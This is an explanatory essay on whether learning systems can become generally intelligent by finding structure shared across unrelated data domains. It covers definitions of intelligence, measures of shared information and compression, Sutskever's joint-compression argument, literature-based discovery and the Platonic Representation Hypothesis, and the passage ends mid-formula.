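# Can learning systems reach general intelligence by finding cross-domain structure?

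## The proposal and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Most working AI systems of the last century lacked this range. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Researchers have long disagreed about how to build more general machines, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces two old answers. Early AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky expected to encode human skills as formal rules and store human knowledge in databases. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine might start out more like a child, with little built-in mechanism, and acquire its skills by learning.

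An ambitious version of Turing's answer is to give a learning system data from many unrelated fields, such as protein sequences, piano music and English text, while building in as few human assumptions as possible about how those fields work or relate to one another. On this view, the system will become broadly competent by finding regularities that connect the fields.

A domain is a field with its own subject matter. A modality is the form of the data, such as text, images or sound. A recipe read aloud and the same recipe in print differ in modality but not in domain.

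The proposal is easier to assess as three separate claims:

1. Unrelated datasets share structure, meaning that some regularity in one makes another easier to predict or to learn.
2. A learning system can find that structure without people building in assumptions about what it is or where it lies.
3. A learning system that has found enough of it is generally intelligent.

None of these guarantees the next. Protein sequences and piano music might share a lot of structure that no learner can find unaided. A learner might also find everything they share and benefit little. For example, both have some symbols that appear often and others that appear rarely, but learning this hardly makes a system more intelligent.

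### How a network learns by prediction

The learning system is nearly always a neural network, which is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. If the data are English text, the network takes in "the cat sat on the" as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. The training program then checks which word did come next and scores the error as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. The program uses calculus to find which way a small change in each weight would move the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over billions of words or more.

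Nobody has to label the data, because the answers are already in it. The same method works on pixels, musical notes or amino acids, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal.

It is less obvious why getting good at prediction should help with anything else. In a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, pointed out that the training procedure optimises one objective while the people who run it care about a different one. Training on uniformly random data would not help, because the data would contain no pattern to learn.

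In practice it often helps. The Decoder describes a 2020 OpenAI experiment, iGPT, in which a network learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The representations it formed were then useful for sorting images into categories.

An embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a trained network uses to represent one item. Similar items usually get similar embeddings. "Cup" and "mug" appear in much the same sentences, so a network that gives them similar embeddings will predict well. Each list can be read as the coordinates of a point, which makes a whole dataset a cloud of points. The pattern of distances and neighbourhoods in that cloud is its geometry. Much of the evidence on cross-domain structure comes from comparing the clouds of two networks.

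iGPT was pretrained to predict pixels. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, and a narrower stage usually follows. Transfer is a change in performance on one domain caused by training on another. It can be negative, making the network worse. Good performance on piano music after training on English text doesn't establish transfer unless the same network performs differently when trained on the piano music alone. iGPT is weak evidence for the proposal because the network changed tasks but its data were always images.

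Data always leave more than one answer open, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of those answers to the others. Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example in *Universal Intelligence*. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both continuations fit the four numbers, so a learner that prefers 10 does so because of its inductive bias.

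Every learner that generalises has some inductive bias, meaning a preference for some explanations over others. "Without human assumptions" therefore has to mean that people did not supply this preference, or supplied only a very general one, such as a preference for simpler explanations. How far that is possible is in dispute.

### Shared source, shared form and shared procedure

Two datasets can share structure for different reasons. One reason is shared source, as when a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" describe the same dog. This kind of sharing is the easiest to believe in, because a network that predicts photographs well and one that predicts captions well must each learn something about dogs and beaches, even though neither is trained on the other's data.

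Now take a weight bobbing on a spring, and an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With x for the position of the weight and q for the charge on the capacitor, they obey these equations:

spring: m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0

circuit: L·q″ + R·q′ + (1/C)·q = 0

One dash marks a rate of change and two dashes mark the rate at which that rate changes. The equations are the same apart from the letters. The mass m corresponds to the coil's inductance L, friction c to resistance R, and the spring's stiffness k to 1/C, where C is the capacitance. Anyone who can predict how the bobbing dies away can predict how the current dies away by swapping these three constants. Measuring the spring does not measure anything in the circuit, but the two have shared form, which means that different things follow the same mathematical pattern.

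Two domains share procedure when they require the learner to perform similar operations, whether or not they describe the same thing. In computer code, brackets must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, so predicting the next closing bracket requires keeping track of the open ones and closing the most recent first. Some English sentences require a similar operation. In "the report that the auditors whom the board hired wrote was late", three nouns (report, auditors, board) come first, and their verbs follow in reverse order: the board hired, the auditors wrote, the report was late. A network that has learned to track brackets may be able to use the same mechanism on clauses.

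The border between form and procedure is blurry, and one could fairly describe nesting as a mathematical pattern that code and prose both follow. Form and procedure differ mainly in where one would look for evidence. Shared form is a fact about the processes that generated the data and doesn't depend on the existence of neural networks. Establishing shared procedure requires showing that the same computation helps with both datasets, for example by training a network on one and measuring how quickly it learns the other.

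Evidence for one kind of sharing is not evidence for the others. If the embeddings of photographs and captions turn out to have much the same geometry, that would suggest a shared source, but it would give no reason to expect the same of proteins and piano music, which don't depict the same things. If training on code speeds up learning on prose, that would suggest a shared procedure, but it would leave open whether any item of code corresponds to any item of prose.

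The argument for the proposal is easy to state in general terms and illustrate with favourable cases, as Sutskever does in his talk. His argument is that, for any two datasets X and Y, a good enough learner will use patterns in X to help with Y. His examples are translation between languages, speech and text, and simple ciphers. In translation and speech recognition, the two datasets largely describe the same world, and a cipher is the same message in encoded form. The proposal's first claim is that X helps with Y even when the two have no subject in common, and these examples do not bear on that claim.

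### Two definitions of general intelligence

The third claim cannot be tested until someone says what general intelligence is. Two definitions have been especially explicit, and they pull apart.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever lies on the other side of the exchange, such as a game or a simulated world. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

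Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

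Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because chess is one fairly complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that a much simpler program would score higher. It would keep a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it would choose the action that looked best, and otherwise it would choose one at random. Such a program can exploit at least some regularity in almost any environment.

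The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, which makes an equally weighted average impossible. Treating every possible outcome of every problem as equally likely creates a worse problem. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that no method can then do better on average than any other, so the idea of general intelligence no longer makes sense. Legg and Hutter avoid this by assuming that simple environments matter more. However, their weighting makes Υ incomputable, because no program can work out K for every environment. One can reason with the definition, but a practical test could only approximate it.

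Chollet objects to measuring performance at all without asking how the system came by it. People can "buy" skill for a machine, either by programming in what they know about the task or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the heart of the formula is the ratio

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

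The full definition multiplies this ratio by the required skill level and the value placed on the task, then averages the result over possible courses of training and a chosen range of tasks.

Every quantity in the ratio is measured in program length, relative to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program that could be derived from the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information that training adds, step by step. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. A system therefore scores high if it ends up able to handle situations well beyond those its starting knowledge and training would account for.

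The two definitions differ on whether a gigantic look-up table is intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up a suitable stored reply to anything that might come up. A larger table could list the best action after every possible history, up to some enormous length, in every reasonably simple environment. Its Υ would be very high, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about how well a system works, even if its means are absurdly inefficient.

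On Chollet's formula, the same table scores close to zero. The table contains the solution to each task before training starts, so priors are about 1. Training adds nothing relevant, so experience is about 0. The initial system already supplies everything the tasks require, so generalisation difficulty is also about 0, and 0 divided by 1 is 0. Nobody could build such a table, but the disagreement carries over to systems that people do build. A network trained on an enormous range of material may perform well on nearly every task because that material included something similar.

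Chollet's denominator is awkward for the proposal in another way. Suppose that a network learns some structure from music and text that then makes proteins easy to learn. That structure counts as part of the network's priors if measurement begins after pretraining, and as experience if it begins before. Both are in the denominator, so transfer does not raise the score merely by making a new domain easy. The network has to achieve more with the relevant information it has received than another system would with the same amount.

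The definitions also differ in scope. Legg and Hutter want a single scale for any agent, free of human bias. Chollet thinks that no such scale makes sense, and that for now only the range of tasks that matters to people is worth measuring against. Legg and Hutter's definition is a more natural fit for a proposal that aims to leave out human assumptions, but it is also easier to satisfy simply by covering many tasks.

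An agent can perform well on average without being general. Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent can raise its average by adding tricks that each help with only a small group of tasks. On this account, a general agent is one whose success is similar across a wide range of tasks. An agent that fails at everything would then be perfectly general, so ability has to be measured separately.

### Why transfer is the motive

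The proposal rests on the hope that a machine can become general without fresh training for every new domain. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, expressed this hope in a short recorded clip, where he described transfer to a totally new domain as "the key to actually general intelligence". He gave the example of board games, saying he had played so many that he could apply heuristics from them to a new one straight away. He expected the key to transfer to be conceptual knowledge, abstracted from the perceptual details of the setting in which one learned it.

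This is a good reason to care about transfer, but weaker support for the proposal as a whole. A new board game is not a totally new domain to someone who has played dozens of others, because board games share turns, rules and opponents. Hassabis also did not say that a machine could acquire the necessary concepts with few human assumptions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave an example closer to cross-domain transfer, saying that when large language models improve at coding, their general reasoning can improve too. He called this evidence of "some transfer". If the effect holds up under controlled comparison, the most likely explanation is that coding and general reasoning share procedures.

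Hassabis has also described the goal in two ways that roughly match the two definitions. In DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis: The interview*, he describes general intelligence as the capability to do a wide range of tasks, and at the human level, more or less everything that people can do cognitively. In an interview published by CMSWire, he uses "general" to refer to learning, so a general system is one that can learn new knowledge in any domain. A system that finds cross-domain structure might do a wide range of tasks but still lack this ability to learn.

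The proposal would look weaker if networks trained on many unrelated domains learned a new one no faster than networks given the same amount of training on a single domain. It would also look weaker if training across domains helped only when the datasets described the same things, or only when people had built in the connection beforehand.

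## Measuring what two datasets share

The proposal's first claim is that unrelated datasets share structure. Testing it requires measuring how much two datasets share, and the right measure depends on whether their records can be paired. A city's weather readings and hospital admissions can be paired by date, but nothing links a particular protein sequence to a particular piano piece.

### Datasets with matching records

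Suppose that two tables each have one row per day, with weather readings in one and hospital admissions in the other. The most familiar measure is the correlation between a column x of one table and a column y of the other:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where the sums run over the days, and x̄ and ȳ are the columns' averages. The product on top is positive on days when both columns are above average or both are below it, and negative on days when they are on opposite sides. The division keeps r between −1 and 1. At either extreme, the points lie exactly on a straight line.

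Correlation therefore misses relationships that don't roughly follow a straight line. If admissions rise in both very cold and very hot weather, the two effects can cancel and leave r close to 0, even though temperature predicts admissions well.

Correlating columns one pair at a time can also miss a link that depends on several columns at once. For example, one table might hold recordings from two microphones. The first picks up a speaker and some traffic, with the traffic ten times as strong, and the second picks up only the traffic, at the same strength as the first. Another table holds readings from a vibration sensor on the speaker's throat. The sensor's correlation with the first microphone is about 0.1, and its correlation with the second is 0. But subtracting the second recording from the first gives a signal that matches the sensor perfectly.

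Canonical correlation analysis looks for combinations like this. It chooses a weight for every column so that the weighted sum of one table's columns, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, correlates as strongly as possible with the weighted sum of the other's, b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + …. For the microphones, the weights would be 1 and −1. The method can then look for more pairs of sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones.

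Canonical correlation analysis finds only straight-line relationships, and with enough columns it will find one even between unrelated datasets. If both tables have 200 columns and 365 rows, some pair of weighted sums will correlate perfectly even if every entry is a random number, because there are 400 weights to choose and only 365 rows to fit.

Mutual information covers links of any shape. It is the number of bits that knowing X saves, on average, in predicting Y:

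I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all combinations of values and p is how often each occurs. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. Suppose that cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and that admissions are high on cold and hot days and low on mild ones. With the temperature scored as −1, 0 or 1, the correlation is exactly 0, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is everything there is to know about whether admissions are high.

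The probabilities are hard to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no columns have more than a million possible combinations, and a year of daily records covers almost none of them. Small samples also tend to produce estimates of shared information above zero even when the variables are unrelated. Measuring one pair of columns at a time keeps the number of combinations small but can miss all the shared information. For example, if two columns record tosses of fair coins and a third records whether the tosses matched, neither toss alone gives any information about the third column, but the two together determine it.

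### How chance links multiply

A learner that searches for links between fields will make a huge number of comparisons. Two tables of 1,000 columns each give a million pairs of columns to compare. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one in the data, so about one unrelated pair in a thousand will have a p-value below 0.001. Even if the tables are unrelated, about 1,000 pairs will pass that threshold, and each would look convincing on its own.

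The strictest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false link at 5% across a million pairs, each pair needs a p-value below 0.00000005. With 100 rows, this raises the required correlation from about 0.32 to about 0.5, so many weak but real links will be missed.

A milder correction limits the expected share of false links among the links a researcher accepts. To keep that share to 5%, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every link up to the last one whose p-value is no bigger than 0.05 × its rank / 1,000,000. If 500 pairs have very small p-values, the threshold for the 500th is 500 times as high as under the strict correction.

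Another safeguard is to reserve some rows, search the rest, and test only the links found on the reserved rows. If the search turned up about 1,000 false links, only about one would pass the same threshold again. This works only if the researcher doesn't keep adjusting the search until the links hold in the reserved rows, since that makes those rows part of the search.

In a shuffling test, the researcher scrambles the order of the rows in one of the real tables, so that Monday's weather sits beside some other day's admissions, then counts the links between the tables. This is repeated perhaps a thousand times. Each table keeps its internal patterns, and only the correspondence between the tables disappears. Keeping those patterns matters when columns resemble one another. If 50 columns all record the temperature in slightly different places, one chance link becomes 50, and a formula that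 assumes independent tests will greatly overstate the statistical significance of the total.

Series that share a trend can get past both of these safeguards. The height of a young tree and the number of smartphone owners both rose every year during the 2010s, so they correlate strongly. If both keep rising, the correlation will also hold in later years that the researcher held back. Shuffling makes the link look even more convincing, because it destroys the tree's upward trend and leaves the real pair far more strongly correlated than any shuffled one. The tree's height predicts smartphone ownership only because both rise over time.

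One remedy is to correlate year-to-year changes instead of levels. Another is to test whether adding the tree's past heights improves a prediction of smartphone ownership based on past ownership. Economists call this the Granger causality test, although passing it doesn't establish a cause.

### Must large databases contain false patterns?

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that the size of a dataset alone can produce meaningless patterns. They criticize a 2008 essay in which Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order is unavoidable.

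The string 01100110 has no three identical digits that are equally spaced. Adding a 0 at the end creates such a trio at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of nine digits contain such a trio. Van der Waerden's theorem generalises this to any finite number of symbols and any length k, since every sufficiently long string contains k equally spaced copies of one symbol.

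Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relationships. Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Suppose someone labels every pair of records in a database "similar" or "dissimilar", by any rule. If the database is large enough, it must contain a group of any chosen size in which every pair has the same label, even if the records are random.

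Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They then count how many databases are random, meaning that no shorter program prints them. Fewer than one string in 2^m can be compressed by more than m digits, so almost all long strings are random. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in large databases are spurious.

The theorems are correct, but they prove much less about a learner that checks its predictions on new data. Suppose the learner finds 1s at positions 1, 5 and 9 and predicts another at position 13. In a random string, this prediction will be right half the time, so the chance that ten such predictions all succeed is 1 in 1,024. Ramsey theory guarantees that a pattern exists somewhere in the data already collected, but gives no reason to expect it to continue. Calude and Longo don't consider this kind of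 check.

The patterns that a dataset must contain simply because it is large are also small. Mathematicians can construct strings of more than 15 billion binary digits that contain no 30 evenly spaced identical digits. By contrast, a weekly rhythm in hospital admissions would show up in thousands of weeks.

The counting step has a different problem. It treats every possible string as equally likely to be a database. Hernández-Orallo pointed out that general intelligence would be meaningless if every possible problem were equally likely. Calude and Longo's own example is evidence against the assumption about strings. They cite a test in which the best compression program shrank files to about 86.4% of their size on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has less than a 1 in 10^82 chance of shrinking that much. The files people keep routinely shrink that much, so they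 are very different from typical strings.

Calude and Longo are right that finding a regularity in a large database is not, by itself, evidence that the regularity means anything. They also argue separately against predicting by analogy with the past. By Kac's lemma, the average time a system takes to return to a state is one divided by the probability of that state. In their example, 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and every second one ball moves from the urn it is in to the other. On average, the balls would take about 2^100 seconds to all return to the first urn, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

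A serious objection to prediction by look-up is that earlier situations usually never repeat. The objection is weaker against a learner that has found a rule, since a learner with the equation for a weight on a spring can predict positions that never occurred in the training data.

### Shared information without matching records

None of these measures applies to a dataset of proteins and a dataset of piano music, because their rows don't correspond. One alternative is to measure how much shorter a single description of both datasets is than two separate descriptions combined.

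The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Legg and Hutter used the same quantity to weight environments. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but printing a record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly take a program about a million bits long. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them.

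If K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both files, the information they share is

K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If the files have nothing in common, a joint program is about as long as the two separate programs combined, and the result is about zero. If y is a copy of x, the joint program is barely longer than the program for x alone, and the result is about K(x).

K depends on the programming language, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates one into the other. That difference is negligible for a gigabyte of data but can be larger than K itself for a short file. There are also small overheads, such as the bits needed to mark where x ends and y begins.

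More importantly, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out that two files can share information because each already contains the same structure, without forming any new structure together. Two English novels on different subjects share thousands of words and a grammar, but putting them side by side may not reveal any structure beyond what each already has.

The larger obstacle, as with Legg and Hutter's environments, is that no program can compute K for every file. Trying all the short programs in turn would fail because some never finish, and no general method can identify which. Ordinary compression software gives an upper limit on K. A compressed file together with the software that unpacks it is a program that prints the original, so K is at most their combined length.

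Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turned this into a practical measure. With C(x) for the compressed size of x and C(xy) for the compressed size of the two files joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = ( C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)} ) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 together. They share 1,000 + 1,200 − 1,500 = 700 bytes, and the distance is (1,500 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 0.42. If they compress to 2,150 bytes together, they share only 50 bytes and the distance is 0.96. A distance near 0 means the files are nearly the same, and a distance near 1 means almost nothing in one file helped the compressor shrink the other.

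The division is there because a difference of a given size matters less between larger datasets. In Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's example, two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 places are very different, but two nuclear genomes of three billion bases with the same number of differences are almost identical.

The measure needs no knowledge of the subject. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to build a family tree of 24 species from their mitochondrial DNA, and the tree agreed with the accepted biology. They also used it to sort 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music by genre, with six errors. But the strongest similarity isn't always the one people have in mind. When Cilibrasi and Vitanyi compared English translations of Russian authors, the texts grouped partly by translator.

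These results are mostly about similarity within a domain. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi mixed files of completely different kinds in one test, but the correct result was to group files of the same kind. The proposal depends on the opposite result, a link between files of different kinds.

Compression distance is an imprecise measure of what two datasets share. Distances in Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's experiments often fell between 0.85 and 1.2, although in theory they should never exceed 1. Nobody can calculate how far a given distance is from the ideal one, which is based on Kolmogorov complexity (K). A better compressor brings each compressed size closer to K, but it can still make the distance less accurate, because the formula subtracts one size from another and then divides.

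The choice of compression software can also greatly affect the measured distance. The program gzip replaces a repeated sequence with a reference to an earlier copy, but it can refer back only about 32 kilobytes. It therefore compresses two identical copies of a 100-kilobyte novel, joined together, to about twice the compressed size of one, giving a distance near 1.

A small amount of sharing should also be compared with a baseline. The 50 shared bytes in the example might only reflect a few symbols that appear often in both files. One check is to scramble the order of the symbols in one file, which preserves their frequencies, and measure how much sharing remains.

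Shared form is especially hard to detect this way. Recordings of a spring and an electrical circuit may never contain the same sequence of numbers, so gzip would have little to reuse. An ideal compressor could write the common equation once and supply two sets of constants, but this might save only a few hundred bytes out of several megabytes of noisy measurements. The distance would stay close to 1 even though the common equation is the most useful thing to know about either recording. Counting shared bits measures how much shorter the description gets, without considering how hard the shared part was to find.

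### Sutskever's argument from joint compression

A neural network can be a much stronger compressor than gzip. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor by using about log₂(1/p) bits to encode a symbol that the predictor gave probability p. This is also the prediction error used in network training, so a network's total error on a dataset is the size of the compressed data in bits, excluding the space needed to describe the network itself.

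Ilya Sutskever's August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, builds on this equivalence. Unsupervised learning is learning from data without labels, such as predicting the next word. Sutskever wanted a guarantee for it like the one for supervised learning, where people supply the right answers. A supervised learner that does well on its training examples will also do well on new examples from the same source, if it has enough training examples relative to its number of adjustable parts. Unsupervised learning had no such guarantee that, for example, predicting pixels would help with recognising dogs.

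Let X be a large unlabelled dataset and Y the data for the task that people care about. Sutskever's argument begins with a compressor C that is good enough to satisfy

C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Any saving from compressing the datasets together must come from structure they share. A better compressor uses more of that structure, and Sutskever equates the saving with the shared information defined above.

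He then asks about a learner's regret, which is how much more help another method could have extracted from X. The ideal is K(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given access to X. No other method can beat this by more than a small margin, the length of that method's software, because the ideal program could always include a copy of it.

Networks in 2023 could not consult an entire training dataset while learning another. Sutskever's way round this uses an identity that holds up to a small logarithmic term:

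K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X)

The shortest program that produces both datasets, X and Y, is about as long as the shortest program for X plus the shortest program that produces Y given X. Compressing the datasets together should therefore capture how much X helps in compressing Y. In practice, this corresponds to training one network on both datasets.

A blog post, *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, gives an example with two collections of photographs. X is a large unlabelled set, and Y is a smaller set with category labels. A program that prints the labels without access to X might have to contain all the weights of a large network. If it has access to X, it can instead contain instructions for training the network on X, the weights of one small additional layer, and a list of corrections for the labels it still gets wrong. This program can be far shorter because it recreates most of the network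 from X instead of storing it.

As long as the argument concerns K, it is exact up to small terms, because the inequality, the low-regret guarantee and the identity are all theorems. The equivalence between prediction and compression is also exact for networks.

Sutskever applies K to real networks by analogy, which he introduces with "if you squint hard enough". He treats training as a search through the programs that a network can represent, and suggests that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. But no theorem guarantees that training will find a short program whenever one exists. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports from the talk's Q&A that the order of the data can also change what a network learns, though it does not affect K.

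A network with too few weights can do worse on two datasets together than two separate networks would. This is called negative transfer, and it violates the opening inequality.

K also ignores running time. By this measure, a long text and a copy encrypted with a good modern cipher and a 256-bit key share almost everything, because a program that prints both needs only the text, the cipher and the key. But a learner without the key would find practically nothing in common between them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) concludes that classical Kolmogorov complexity is not an adequate foundation for the study of efficient learning, which also requires a theory of how hard short descriptions are to find.

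Sutskever's evidence from real networks was iGPT, the pixel predictor. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier that used the network's internal numbers categorised images more accurately. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this approach nearly matched the best unsupervised methods of the time. Sutskever acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain why such a simple classifier works.

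The most important limitation for the proposal is in the exact part of the argument, where low regret means only that the learner has wasted none of the help that X offers. X may not offer any, and Sutskever himself said that the unlabelled data might contain the answer or might be totally useless. His argument gives a reason to expect that strong learners will exploit shared structure, but not that proteins and piano music have much of it.

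### Links between separate literatures

Researchers have had more success with datasets that cover the same things without referring to each other. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's disease reported abnormally viscous blood and platelets that clumped too readily. The two literatures did not cite each other, and no study had linked fish oil to the disease.

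Swanson looked for an intermediate term B that connects A with C, where papers mention A with B and B with C but never A with C. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reruns the search by computer, using only paper titles and excluding papers that belong to both literatures. The Raynaud's titles contain 4,554 different terms and the fish oil titles contain 1,059. Only 27 terms appear in both, including "blood viscosity", "platelet aggregation" and "vascular reactivity", all three of which Swanson had identified.

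The rerun is easier than the original discovery because it starts with both fish oil and Raynaud's disease. A search that starts only with Raynaud's disease would have to compare fish oil with every other substance that shares some terms with the disease, and some of those matches could be due to chance.

*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) states that clinical research later confirmed Swanson's hypothesis. A small early trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo.

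This is a clear case of shared source. Both literatures describe human blood and use the same words for its properties. It shows that useful knowledge can go unnoticed when it is split between two literatures, but the researchers had already turned their observations into concepts like viscosity. A learner with raw measurements from two fields would have to find the concepts as well as the link.

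Automated versions of the method often produce false leads, sometimes because a term is ambiguous. In *SKiM-GPT*, Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025) give the example of "AHR", which can mean a gene or a statistic called the adjusted hazard ratio. They added a language model that reads the abstracts behind each proposed link and scores how well they support it. For all 14 hypotheses tested, the model's typical score pointed in the same direction as that of four human experts. This comparison tests whether the model rates the evidence as the experts do, not whether the hypotheses are true.

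The field's evaluations have often been weak, according to reviews cited in *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026). Researchers have responded by training systems on papers up to some date and testing them on later discoveries. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues did this in *Hakken* (2026) with a system developed at Sony AI. They reduced the biomedical literature to about 7.1 million statements, each connecting two of 254,806 entities, such as a drug and a disease, through one of 23 types of relation. They trained the system on relations that first appeared by 2020, then had it predict which types of relation would later appear between given pairs.

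Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of true relations it found, was 51% when averaged equally over the relation types. Random assignment scored 4%, and a method that copied the relations of similar pairs scored 29%. This is strong evidence that earlier papers contain usable information about later findings. But predicting the relation between a given pair is easier than choosing a promising pair from the roughly 32 billion possible pairs of 254,806 entities.

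The answers may also have leaked into the test. Hakken includes a language model released in 2024, which may have learned during pretraining about discoveries made after 2020. Besold and colleagues consider this very unlikely but can't rule it out. The problem is worse in their tests with cut-offs of 1990, 2000 and 2010, because the language model came out long after the discoveries it was supposed to predict. But leakage probably doesn't explain the main result, because an earlier version of Hakken without a language model also scored 51%.

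*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this risk by testing language models only on biology papers that appeared after the models' release. The first test used papers from December 2025 and January 2026. The models tested then were good at retrieving known biology but poor at deriving the new findings from it, even in areas where they had a strong grasp of the basic concepts.

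Besold and colleagues also tried to make new discoveries with Hakken, which generated about 1.5 million hypotheses about genes connected with ageing. After an automated filter narrowed these down, biologists chose three that interested them, and an outside laboratory tested those three. It found evidence that the gene TP53 affects the activity of BAMBI and that RAF1 affects TNF, but no support for a predicted link between SOAT1 and STAT3.

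Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate between about 10% and 99%. The biologists' judgement may also account for some of the success, and TP53 influences so many genes that guesses about it have a fair chance of being right. It would have been better if the same laboratory had also tested some hypotheses that the biologists had chosen without Hakken.

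## Do separately trained networks find the same structure?

The proposal's second claim is that a learning system can find shared structure without people building in assumptions about it. One way to test this is to train networks separately on different kinds of data and compare the geometry of their embeddings. Suppose one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. If both place dogs near wolves and far from teapots, each must have found that arrangement in its own data.

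### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even in different modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that they converge more as they grow larger. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Pictures and captions are like the shadows, and the networks are, by hypothesis, recovering a model of the world that cast them.

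Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. As networks are trained on more tasks and more data, fewer representations work well for all of them. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggested this tendency gets stronger as networks get larger.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. Suppose that the world is a series of separate events, and that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A network learns to tell whether two pictures come from nearby moments or unrelated ones. If it learns this perfectly, the dot product of two pictures' embeddings (multiply the lists number by number and add the results) will be

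log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ) + a constant

where p(a, b) is the probability that pictures a and b occur close together. This logarithm is the same term that mutual information averages, and it is high for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. Because each event has one picture and one caption, the captions have exactly the same probabilities as the pictures. A network trained on the captions would therefore learn the same table of similarities.

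Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are to one another from how often they appear close together in photographs. These similarities roughly matched those in language models, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

Most pictures and captions don't correspond exactly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains. Huh and colleagues accepted that two networks can't converge completely if their data contain different information, but left open how much this matters in practice.

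### The original test

Comparing a vision network with a language network requires items that both can represent. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision network embedded each picture, and the language network embedded its caption.

Their main score was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, it takes the k pictures whose embeddings are closest to picture i, called A(i), and the k captions whose embeddings are closest to caption i, called B(i). The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over all n items:

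overlap = (1/n) · Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

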